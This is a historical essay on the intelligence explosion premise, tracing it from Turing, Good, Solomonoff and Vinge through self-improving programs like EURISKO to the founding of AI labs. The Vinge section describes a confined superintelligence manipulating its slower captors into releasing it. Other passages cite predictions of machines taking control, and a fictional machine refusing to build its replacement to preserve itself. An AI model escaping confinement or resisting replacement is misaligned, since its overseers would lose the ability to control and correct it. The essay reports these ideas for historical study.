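# The Intelligence Explosion and the Founding of AI Labs

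## What the premise says and what would show that it mattered

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, caused by each generation of machines designing a better one. The British statistician I. J. Good put the phrase into print in 1965. For several decades the idea interested mainly science-fiction writers and a few computer scientists and philosophers. Then people who took it seriously began to found organisations. The Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, opened in 2000. DeepMind followed in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The last three now build some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

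It is debatable how much the idea of an intelligence explosion influenced the founding of AI labs. Founders also want money, scientific fame and a good problem to work on, and some of them would probably have started a lab even if Good had never proposed the idea. Judging its influence requires knowing exactly what the founders are supposed to have believed.

### The premise in three steps

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Yampolskiy (2015), in a survey of self-improving software, quotes Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Later writers mostly say "superintelligence"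 where Good said "ultraintelligent machine".

The premise that matters for the labs is somewhat looser than Good's argument. Under it, machines reach human skill at designing AI, they then improve AI, and the improvements compound, so that progress becomes very fast and its consequences very large. The first step requires less than Good's did, since a machine that matched people at AI research and little else would satisfy it.

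The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three ways a machine could improve AI: better software, better chip designs and better chip production. Each could feed back into the next round of AI. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first and chip production last. The software feedback loop is also the fastest, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

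Most of the dispute is about compounding, which newcomers tend to overlook. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute, explained it with an example about savings in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, and they stay at $100,500 a year. Suppose instead that he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four fifths of the interest. His holdings then grow by 4 per cent a year, each year's gain is bigger than the last, and the total doubles in about eighteen years.

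Yudkowsky's software version of the single bond is an optimising compiler, a program that turns human-written code into efficient machine instructions. Running the compiler on its own code makes it faster, but doing so again brings no further gains. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) explains that the new compiler works faster but no better, because it will never find an optimisation that the old one missed. Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a program that could find new optimisations and redesign itself to use them. It would start out less capable than a person, but its makers would build it to understand and rewrite itself.

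One can accept that AI will improve AI and still doubt that the improvements will compound. In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts, some of them from the leading AI companies, to discuss exactly this. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, set out four ways things might go:

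- AI raises research productivity by perhaps 20 per cent, then tenfold, then a hundredfold, as each gain helps to clear the next obstacle.
- AI does more and more of the research, but the effort yields too little to pay for another round, and capabilities level off early.
- AI speeds up coding and experiments, while work it cannot do, such as conceiving whole research programmes, sets the overall pace.
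- Researchers keep finding that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people remain central even if progress is quick.

The participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was. They also doubted that new data would settle the question in advance, since each camp could explain away what the other took for proof. If people watching the process from inside the companies could not resolve the question in 2025, nobody founding an institute in 2000 or a company in 2010 could have, so the founders who accepted the premise did so because of an argument.

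"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years or decades. Older texts use "hard" and "soft" instead. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, a page from an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, adds that the process would run until it met some limit, which believers conjecture to lie far above human intelligence. An explosion therefore does not require endless growth, and it does not require a fast takeoff either. A founder's view on speed can matter more than the premise itself, because a six-month lead over a rival matters much more if takeoff lasts weeks than if it lasts twenty years.

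### Three things people call a singularity

Founders and journalists often use "singularity" for all this, which causes a good deal of confusion. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people had combined three separate ideas into one, and he distinguished them.

Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the coming decades will bring more change than past ones did. In its strong form, the acceleration follows smooth curves that can be used to predict when particular advances will arrive. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of people with computers around 2045.

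The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge instead meant a limit to prediction. Once minds smarter than ours exist, we cannot foresee what they will do, just as nobody can predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing at its level. Yudkowsky calls this the event horizon.

Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about a feedback loop in which smarter minds build still smarter minds. Yudkowsky's strong form compares this to a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

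The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes that we can forecast a world with smarter-than-human machines, which Vinge denied. They also assume that progress will continue at the same pace after those machines take over the research, which an intelligence explosion would prevent.

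The premise is only the intelligence explosion, not every idea called "the singularity". A founder who had read Kurzweil and expected cheap, powerful computers by a certain date had good reason to start an AI company without believing that AI would repeatedly improve itself. So the word "singularity" in someone's old notes proves little until we know which idea the writer meant.

People still use "singularity" inconsistently. "We are now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026, and Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and later became its rival, wrote much the same. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the word as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is close to Good's meaning. But Altman's 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", describes a gradual change in which each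 new ability soon becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technology at all. Confusingly, that description sounds a lot like Vinge's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential".

### AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has the same problem. AI companies disagree on what it means, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Some use it for any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve it for a system that improves models entirely by itself.

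Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives an everyday example of the loose sense. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's AI model, along with access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally have taken two or three days. AI had helped to make AI, but a person had chosen the problem, and people still decided what to train and why.

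An Anthropic co-founder describes the strict sense in TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*: you tell the system "Make a better version of yourself", and it does so with no further help. The system would pick the research questions, run the training and check the result, and its successor could then carry out the same request. Anthropic reserves the term RSI for this case and wrote in June 2026 that it had not got there. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also holds to the strict sense. In TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), she says that labs using AI for as much of their work as they can are doing something different from the classic idea, in which the process needs no humans.

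The loose sense covers a wide range of practices, some of them routine. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press for the ABC News article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Toner and colleagues note that some observers on the Georgetown workshop's side of the debate see this as no bigger a change than the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Altman has been readier to see the beginnings of the loop. Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that Altman had that year called AI's help to scientists "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while acknowledging that it was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code unaided.

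A rough way to distinguish a useful tool from a strong feedback loop is to change the quality of the tool and see how much the pace of research changes. Yudkowsky applied this test to Intel in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He had never worked there, but he guessed that if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the doubling time of chip power might rise only from eighteen months to nineteen, because computers helped the engineers but a shortage of computing was not what limited them. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed, each faster chip would make them think faster, and the pace would change a great deal. A commenter objected that no one could design a modern chip without modern computers to simulate it, and Yudkowsky conceded the point only for simulating the physics of new chip technologies. The test is sound, even though the nineteen-month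 figure is a guess.

It also shows that the premise doesn't require the strict sense. The gains could still compound with people in charge of the research, provided that better AI sped those people up enough. Anthropic argues this on the grounds that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, researchers who hand it everything else can each steer far more work than before.

### One premise, four policies

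Suppose someone accepts all of this. What should that person do? The premise gives no answer, and believers have drawn at least four.

Good wanted the machine built soon. His paper opened with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which is also the first entry in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Someone who accepts the premise but has more worldly motives may want to build the machine first simply because the winner could gain a permanent lead.

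Others would put safety first and hold back a powerful machine until somebody knows how to make it pursue what its makers intend, a problem now known as alignment. The Singularity Institute came to see its task in roughly this way. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the institute's aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

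A third answer is to spread the technology widely, so that no single company or state controls the intelligence explosion. One version, which appeared on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), would also use wide access to slow the explosion. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for research on frontier AI, while everyone else could.

Someone who believes the premise may also want to stop the work. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks the labs are getting close to self-improving AI, and called the attempt "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in the ABC News article. The same article reports Musk saying, with no sign of alarm, that people are gradually dropping out of the loop in improving his company's models. The two men agree about where the technology is heading but disagree on other questions,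 such as whether anyone can make it safe in time and whether rivals would stop too.

Real organisations mix the answers. Anthropic builds frontier models as fast as it thinks prudent, but wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) left out that condition and reported the statement as a call for an industry-wide pause. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but also says that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

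A lab's caution or haste does not prove whether its founders expected an intelligence explosion. Cautious founders may have feared misuse by criminals or a public scandal.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence is what founders wrote before they founded anything, such as theses, essays, and emails to friends and possible backers. They had no shares to sell or staff to inspire at that stage. If someone wrote about self-improving machines for years and then gave them as the reason for starting an organisation, the natural explanation is that they believed what they wrote. This is not certain, because people also choose arguments to suit potential funders.

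Mission statements are the next kind of evidence, and their value depends on their wording. The Singularity Institute's stated aim explicitly mentions the intelligence explosion, and anyone who wrote that probably took the idea seriously. A promise to build AI "for the benefit of humanity" is weaker evidence, because it also fits many milder beliefs and a lab might include it to attract recruits.

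Funding is also evidence, but the reasons funders gave at the time deserve more weight than the sums. Axios reported in August 2026 that Recursive Superintelligence, the entrepreneur Richard Socher's company, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Its investors are at least betting on self-improvement, but an investor can back such a company simply because it may become valuable.

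Research choices that would make little sense without the premise are also evidence that it mattered. A coding assistant is poor evidence, even if it might help a lab automate research, because software companies will pay for one. Discovery Loop, the start-up of Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, is a better candidate. According to Axios, it intends to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures. But there could be a more ordinary reason for this, since a company might sensibly try out a research tool on the research it knows best. The more sales or time a company gives up for a choice, the harder it is to explain that choice without the premise.

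Founders' later recollections are weaker evidence than any of these. In July 2026 Altman recalled that a decade earlier superintelligence had felt like a distant dream, which he and his colleagues discussed over lunch without expecting to live to see it. This could show that the idea was present at OpenAI from the start, or that nobody there was acting on it. People also tend to remember the past in ways that fit how things turned out, and by 2026 a reputation for foresight was worth a lot of money. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was publicising its progress towards self-improving AI as it prepared to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A letter from the time deserves more trust than a founder's recollection that disagrees with it, and a claim that rests only on recollection has to remain provisional.

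## From Turing and Good to Vinge, 1945–1993

### Turing's learning machines and von Neumann's word

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, had most parts of the premise by 1951 but never put them together. People remember his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Near the end, Turing (1950) estimated that a good player might need a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty programmers working at his rate would have needed about fifty years to fill it. He proposed instead to build a machine with the mind of a child and teach it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, change its design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but hoped it would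 go faster, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

In that scheme the intelligent designer who improves the machine over many generations is always a person. Elsewhere in the paper Turing came closer to the premise, expecting that machines would soon help to write their own programs and predict the effects of changes to their own structure. He also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", like an atomic pile large enough that the disturbance from a stray neutron grows until it destroys the pile. In a smaller pile the disturbance dies away. Turing thought most human minds resembled the smaller pile, since an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds turn one idea into a whole theory. He didn't claim that the analogy proved anything, and his chain reaction runs through the ideas in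 a single mind, whereas an intelligence explosion would run through a series of designs.

Turing was more willing to talk about machines overtaking people. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk from May 1951, he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel humbled as a species. He said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. In a bolder talk that year, he predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this talk in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline he compiled while he ran the Singularity Institute.

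The word "singularity" has a separate and less certain origin. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 tribute, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the early computers and had died in February 1957. They had discussed how technology kept changing faster, so that history seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity.

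Ulam was paraphrasing, and he described the first draft of his tribute as hasty and uncorrected in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer dated 30 December 1957, now in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Ulam Obituary* file. We therefore can't be sure that von Neumann used the word "singularity". The remark Ulam remembered concerns accelerating change and doesn't mention intelligent machines. Vernor Vinge, who made the word famous, also thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

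### Good's explosion before 1965

I. J. Good was Turing's statistical assistant at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the war, and they later worked together at Manchester. In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM's research laboratory in New York State, and IBM printed the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good was not very impressed, and listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's main contributions.

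Good mentions the explosion only on the last page. Once somebody designs a good enough machine, say for $100 million, it can be put to work designing a better one. At that point, Good wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur. He predicted that people would hand every problem of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good thus recognized the alignment problem from the beginning, though he did not suggest how to solve it.

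Good also expected what we would now call a fast takeoff. He guessed that a mechanical brain would not be much use until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers beforehand, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

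Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the route in more detail. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before. He wanted only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he imagined the two machines meeting at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and deciding to merge.

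In this essay, Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would have organisational problems it could not overcome, as some businesses and countries do. One of the book's editors objected in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor was thinking of psychical research, but the same could be true of designing better computers.

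### The 1965 argument step by step

The famous version is a single paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. Later writers usually start from it, among them the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, who credits Good with the basic argument. With its unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
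2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

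Good supported the claim that people can build the first ultraintelligent machine mostly with a guess about costs. B. V. Bowden, a British computing expert, had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then at double the cost it would probably be ultraintelligent. No evidence supports the factor of two. Like the lizard and baby Newton arguments, it depends on the assumption that intelligence is cheap to increase once you have a working design.

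A less obvious difficulty is that Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, while computers are designed by many people. A machine could be better than every individual engineer and still worse than the thousands who worked for decades to produce it. It might then be unable to improve on its own design, though Good's reasoning seems to be that a much better designer than the people who made it should be able to. Running thousands of copies might close the gap. Good did not discuss this, but Ray Solomonoff later built his forecast around it.

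The largest gap in Good's argument is the step from repeated improvement to an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor 150, the next 175 and the next 187.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 200. Progress also slows if each generation takes twice as long to design as the one before, even when the gains stay the same size. An explosion requires that designing better machines not get harder faster than the designers improve, which Good assumed without argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky later treated this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further intelligence you get by putting intelligence back into the work.

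Good had reasons to think that machines could become much more intelligent than people. In 1962 he had noted that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making us top-heavy, and our neurons about as small as they can be without too much noise. A computer has neither restriction, and he expected its components to work perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. These are good reasons to doubt that human intelligence is near the limit, but they don't help much in estimating how long each step beyond it would take.

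Good did answer one objection from science fiction. In one story, a machine refused to design a better machine because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. He thus treated literal self-improvement as a fallback in case machines refused to design their replacements.

### What people leave out when they quote the paper

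Good barely explained his opening claim, that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created "by microbes and men".

People also tend to drop the condition about docility. The collection of Good's quotations on organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence just before it, which makes his claim unconditional. The condition is also odd, because Good wanted the machine to tell us how to keep it under control. We would be relying on advice from the thing we were unsure we could control. In 1959 he had instead made people responsible for giving the machines the right aim.

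Good's predicted dates were too early. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. These errors don't refute his argument about what would follow if such a machine were built. But he badly underestimated how hard it was to design the first one, so his confidence that later designs would come easily deserves less weight.

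Good also tried to estimate the machine's value in money. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost. But he wrote that the sign of this value was uncertain, because the human race might become redundant. If the value is negative, the same arithmetic justifies spending the money to prevent the machine from being built.

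Most of the paper is about how the brain stores meaning. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought is a large group of neurons, called an assembly, firing together. He added that when an assembly stops firing, smaller groups within it, or subassemblies, stay active for a while and make related assemblies more likely to fire. The meaning of a sentence to a particular listener would lie in the subassemblies it leaves active. This would explain why we remember what someone meant long after we have forgotten the words. If every proposition could be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that linked wordings to one another would need 10,000 links for each pair of related propositions, whereas a brain that stored meanings would need one.

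Good thought that people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. That was a good guess, since today's leading AI systems are large neural networks and reinforcement is part of their training. He offered no theory about the later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

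Late in life, Good changed his mind about whether an intelligence explosion would benefit humanity. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker whose 2013 book on the dangers of AI was excerpted in Gizmodo, found a short autobiographical statement that Good had written in the third person in 1998. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his paper as a product of the Cold War and said he now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings. He still expected the explosion, but his view of the people building the machine had changed, and with it his advice.

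### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American physicist by training who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, was the first of these writers to put the feedback loop into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed the stages he expected AI to go through. He expected a general theory of problem solving to be followed by machines that could usefully work on improving themselves and machines that could read almost any English text. The next stages were a machine about as capable as one person in mathematics, science and industry, then one as capable as the whole community of computer scientists, and finally one many times more capable. Good had gone straight from one clever machine to the explosion, but Solomonoff thought it would take about ten years to get from a machine that matched one researcher to one that matched the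 whole community, mostly because of the expense of paying for ten thousand copies.

His model follows two quantities. The first, *c*, is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and the machines that do the same work. The second, *x*, is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on AI computers, in units such that *R* = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The equations are:

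dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first, the community grows by however many machines the money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set *A* to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that people alone would halve the price of computing every four years, roughly the trend he saw in 1985. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the price halves every two years.

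To combine the equations, divide the second by the first, which gives dx/dc = Ac/R. Integrating from the starting values gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R), and putting this back into the first equation gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because the rate of increase here is roughly proportional to *c* squared, each doubling takes about half as long as the last. In ordinary exponential growth the rate is proportional to *c*, so each doubling takes the same time and the total never becomes infinite. When *R* is about 0.087, the equation reduces to dc/dt = Ac²/2, and the community doubles in about 5.8 years, again in 2.9, again in 1.4, and so on. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to only 11.5 years.

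Solomonoff found that *c* becomes infinite after 4.62 years if *R* is 1, after 11.11 years if it is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if it is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Any positive amount of spending eventually makes *c* infinite, which is a reason to be suspicious of the result.

To put a date on it, he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. With prices halving every four years, they would cost about a thousandth of that, $100 million, around 2025, which is when his equations start. Spending $10 million a year at that price would buy a tenth of a community, so *R* is 0.1 and the "infinity point" falls about 11 years later, around 2036.

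Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required new inventions such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. For future inventions, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. A community of that size might produce a century's worth of science in a year, from relativity and cars to lasers and fusion bombs.

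Good's hidden assumption is easy to see in the model's second equation, where a given number of researchers always produces the same percentage improvement, however advanced computers already are. If improvement instead gets harder in proportion to how good computers have become, the right-hand side becomes *Ac*/*x* and growth no longer reaches infinity. With *R* at 0.1, both quantities settle into ordinary exponential growth and double about every five years. That would still transform the world, but it would not be an intelligence explosion. Solomonoff's only evidence for preferring one version to the other was the record of a few decades, during which the number of researchers had also been growing.

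The equations leave out the software as well. They start once somebody knows how to make a machine do a computer scientist's work. Solomonoff regarded a general theory of problem solving as the main bottleneck, and allowed anything from 1 to 50 years for it. After finishing the essay, he added two corrections. His price for brain-equivalent hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which on his own trend would delay everything by 6 to 13 years. But one large machine should be much more productive than many separate minds of the same total size, because its parts can share everything they know, while human scientists have to share knowledge by talking. He expected the two errors to partly cancel.

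### Vinge turns the argument into a forecast

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University. His website's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first piece in print on the Singularity, but the idea spread through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and predicts that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Yudkowsky came across the idea in Vinge's writing as a teenager and later co-founded an institute devoted to it.

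Vinge quoted Good's paragraph in full, docility included, and agreed that it captured "the essence of the runaway". But he needed more than Good's argument to make a forecast, since Good had only shown what might follow if someone built the machine. Vinge first widened the ways in which it could happen. He described four:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
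- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge thought the event was more likely because there were several routes to it, and the failure of one would not rule out the others. He thought it might well be much easier to enhance people than to build an AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in us. His essay lists modest research projects along these lines, including chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer, but admitted that it might not be, because enhancing individuals could create a sinister elite and humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness.

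Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave specific dates because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. He based them mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which estimated the brain's computing power and extended the hardware trend until machines matched it. Vinge allowed that the software would probably take many false starts, so intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

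Kurzweil extended this way of forecasting from computer chips to technology in general, and his website reprints Vinge's essay under the title *What is the Singularity?* A hardware trend can show when a certain amount of computing will be affordable, but not whether anyone will know what to do with it or whether the machines will then improve themselves.

The experts Vinge cited disagreed even about how far computer hardware was from matching the brain. At a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that it would take ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers already had at least a thousandth of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the brain as much as ten billion times more powerful than those computers.

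Vinge expected a runaway by analogy with the advantage people have over animals. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations even faster would make a similar jump, and he saw "no reason" why they would not create still more intelligent minds at shorter and shorter intervals. Good had made the same assumption, and not seeing a reason against it is fairly weak support. Vinge thought the change might come almost instantly, perhaps surprising the researchers responsible.

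Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about molecular machines, had proposed physically confining such a machine, or binding it with rules, while people examined its results and used them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being the prisoner, locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also led to escape. He called an advantage in speed alone "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind, since a dog that thought for a thousand years would still have only a dog's thoughts.

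Vinge expected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He argued against a ban for the same reason. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that passing laws against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Good came to a similar view about competition in 1998. Vinge's argument is too strong, because it assumes that every competitor wants the machine despite the danger and that none can check on the others. But it gave readers who feared the Singularity a reason to take part in it, and Vinge thought that people could still influence the starting conditions, where small actions could have large effects.

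He also described what would happen if the singularity never came. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than expected, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. We would have some very powerful computers and a golden age of gadgets, but no machine would ever wake up. In 2007 he gave a talk on the question "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

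## Programs written to improve themselves, from EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Solomonoff, Good and Vinge reasoned about self-improving machines without building one. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began trying to build one in 1976. His first program, AM (Automated Mathematician), could not change its own rules, and the way it failed gave him the idea for a program that could.

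### AM runs out of ideas

AM did elementary mathematics. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new ones. One heuristic was to look for examples of a concept, and another was to make the concept more general if examples were rare. AM kept a list of small tasks, ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them, and worked from the top. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It found divisors by trying the inverse of multiplication, and primes by looking for numbers with unusually few divisors.

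After about 200 discoveries, AM began to propose concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a profile of Lenat and his programs. Lenat suspected that the heuristics he had written for sets worked poorly for numbers. He added some new ones by hand, which helped slightly. But he would have had to do the same for every new field AM reached, unless the program could write its own heuristics.

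### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

The new program, EURISKO, stored each piece of knowledge as a "unit" with labelled slots. The unit for a type of gun, for example, had a slot for the kind of weapon and another, called Worth, that rated its usefulness from 0 to 1000. Each heuristic was also a unit, with slots for when it applied and what it did. Because heuristics worked by examining and changing units, they could examine and change one another.

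Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) traces one case in which the program changed its own heuristics. EURISKO had often used a heuristic called H12 successfully, and a second heuristic advised generalising anything with such a record. H12 tested whether it might be relevant with several conditions joined by AND, and a third heuristic changed the AND to OR. The altered rule passed this test much more often but was never actually relevant, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing AND by OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each only some chance of being obeyed, recorded how they performed, and permanently kept the first and a variant of another.

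This is a small but real example of a program learning how to change itself. EURISKO could sometimes improve its ordinary code too. It found that Lisp, the language Lenat had written it in, had a slow test for whether two structures were equal and a fast test for whether they were the same object. It replaced the slow test with the fast one in parts of its own code. Most of these replacements caused bugs, but a few made the program faster. Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would improve the loop that decided what it worked on next, but every attempt produced bugs.

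### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships, so trying every combination was impractical. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for a general rule that explained the win. It used these rules to choose the next alterations. Johnson put the total at about 10,000 battles.

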